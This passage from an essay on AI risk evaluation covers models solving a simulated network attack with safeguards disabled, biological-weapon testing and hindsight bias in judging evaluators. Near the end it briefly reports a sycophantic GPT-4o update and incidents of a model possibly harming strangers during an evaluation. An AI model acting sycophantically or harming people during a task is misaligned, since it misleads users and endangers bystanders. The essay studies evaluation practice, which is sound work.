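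In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the hardest simulation in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

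Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power. The result is strong evidence of ability but much weaker evidence that a criminal using the public version could break into a well-guarded company, because a setup error helped the model, its safeguards were disabled and the network had no defenders.

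The test was too easy because it had no defenders, and it has little room left to measure improvement. A next model twice as good at such attacks would get the same perfect score. The institute could learn more by correcting the error, adding people or software that respond to the attack, and repeating the test with the same models. In general, evaluators need to have a harder test ready before a model solves the current one. Biology experts made a similar misjudgement when they expected AI to match virologists years later than it did.

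### A feared attack that has not happened

Evaluators may also have made the opposite error of testing heavily for something that won't happen. The best candidate is a mass-casualty attack by a novice who builds a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. No such attack is publicly known, but nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons, and developers have spent years on written tests, expert red teaming and laboratory trials.

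The absence of attacks doesn't settle whether the testing was wasted. After the tests raised concerns, companies trained their models to refuse dangerous requests and added filters and monitoring. If these measures stopped or deterred someone, the public would still see no attacks. Relatedly, OpenAI says that safeguards may be needed against harms "that have never been realized".

The period is also far too short. The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey gave yearly risks of 0.3% for a major human-caused epidemic and 1.5% with highly capable AI. The chance of two years without such an epidemic is 99.4% at the lower risk and 97% at the higher, so two years without one give almost no reason to prefer either figure. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to shift the odds between them by a factor of ten.

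A similar case arose in the 1970s, when researchers who combined DNA from different organisms warned the public about a remote risk that their creations would escape and cause harm. Slovic and colleagues quote an account in which the scariest scenarios received the most publicity and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Some leading scientists soon regretted raising the subject. The feared disaster did not happen, but laboratories had adopted containment rules, so its absence doesn't prove that the precautions were unnecessary.

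Evaluators have better ways to judge a test than waiting for a disaster. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from the AI of mid-2025, which suggests that written biology tests had exaggerated the danger from those models. That result is better evidence of the tests' value than the lack of attacks is. Evaluators can also ask before a test whether any possible result would change a decision. If none would, the test is a waste even if the danger is real.

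### Judging the lists in hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers behind the fault-tree experiment, studied this effect with a colleague in the 1970s. They found that people who had made forecasts later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

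The unease of OpenAI's testers looks like stronger evidence in hindsight. People know about it because the GPT-4o update went wrong. If, to use invented numbers, testers had felt uneasy about ten of the company's last 40 updates and two of those ten had proved harmful, blocking all ten would have prevented both failures but delayed eight harmless releases. That may be a good trade, but nobody can judge it from the failures alone.

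It is fairer to judge evaluators by what they knew at the time and how much work a test would have taken. By that standard, the sycophancy failure is hard to excuse, because OpenAI had identified the behaviour, prohibited it and could have tested for it easily. Anthropic's incidents are harder to judge. Checking that a test environment is isolated is also easy, but few people had thought that a model might harm strangers during an evaluation.

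Companies could make later judgements easier by keeping a dated record of the scenarios they reject, with a reason and a rough probability for each. They would also need to record warnings of failures that did not occur. Otherwise, each new incident is likely to dominate the next list. Slovic and colleagues describe the same pattern among people on flood plains, who tend to treat the last flood as the largest they need to prepare for.
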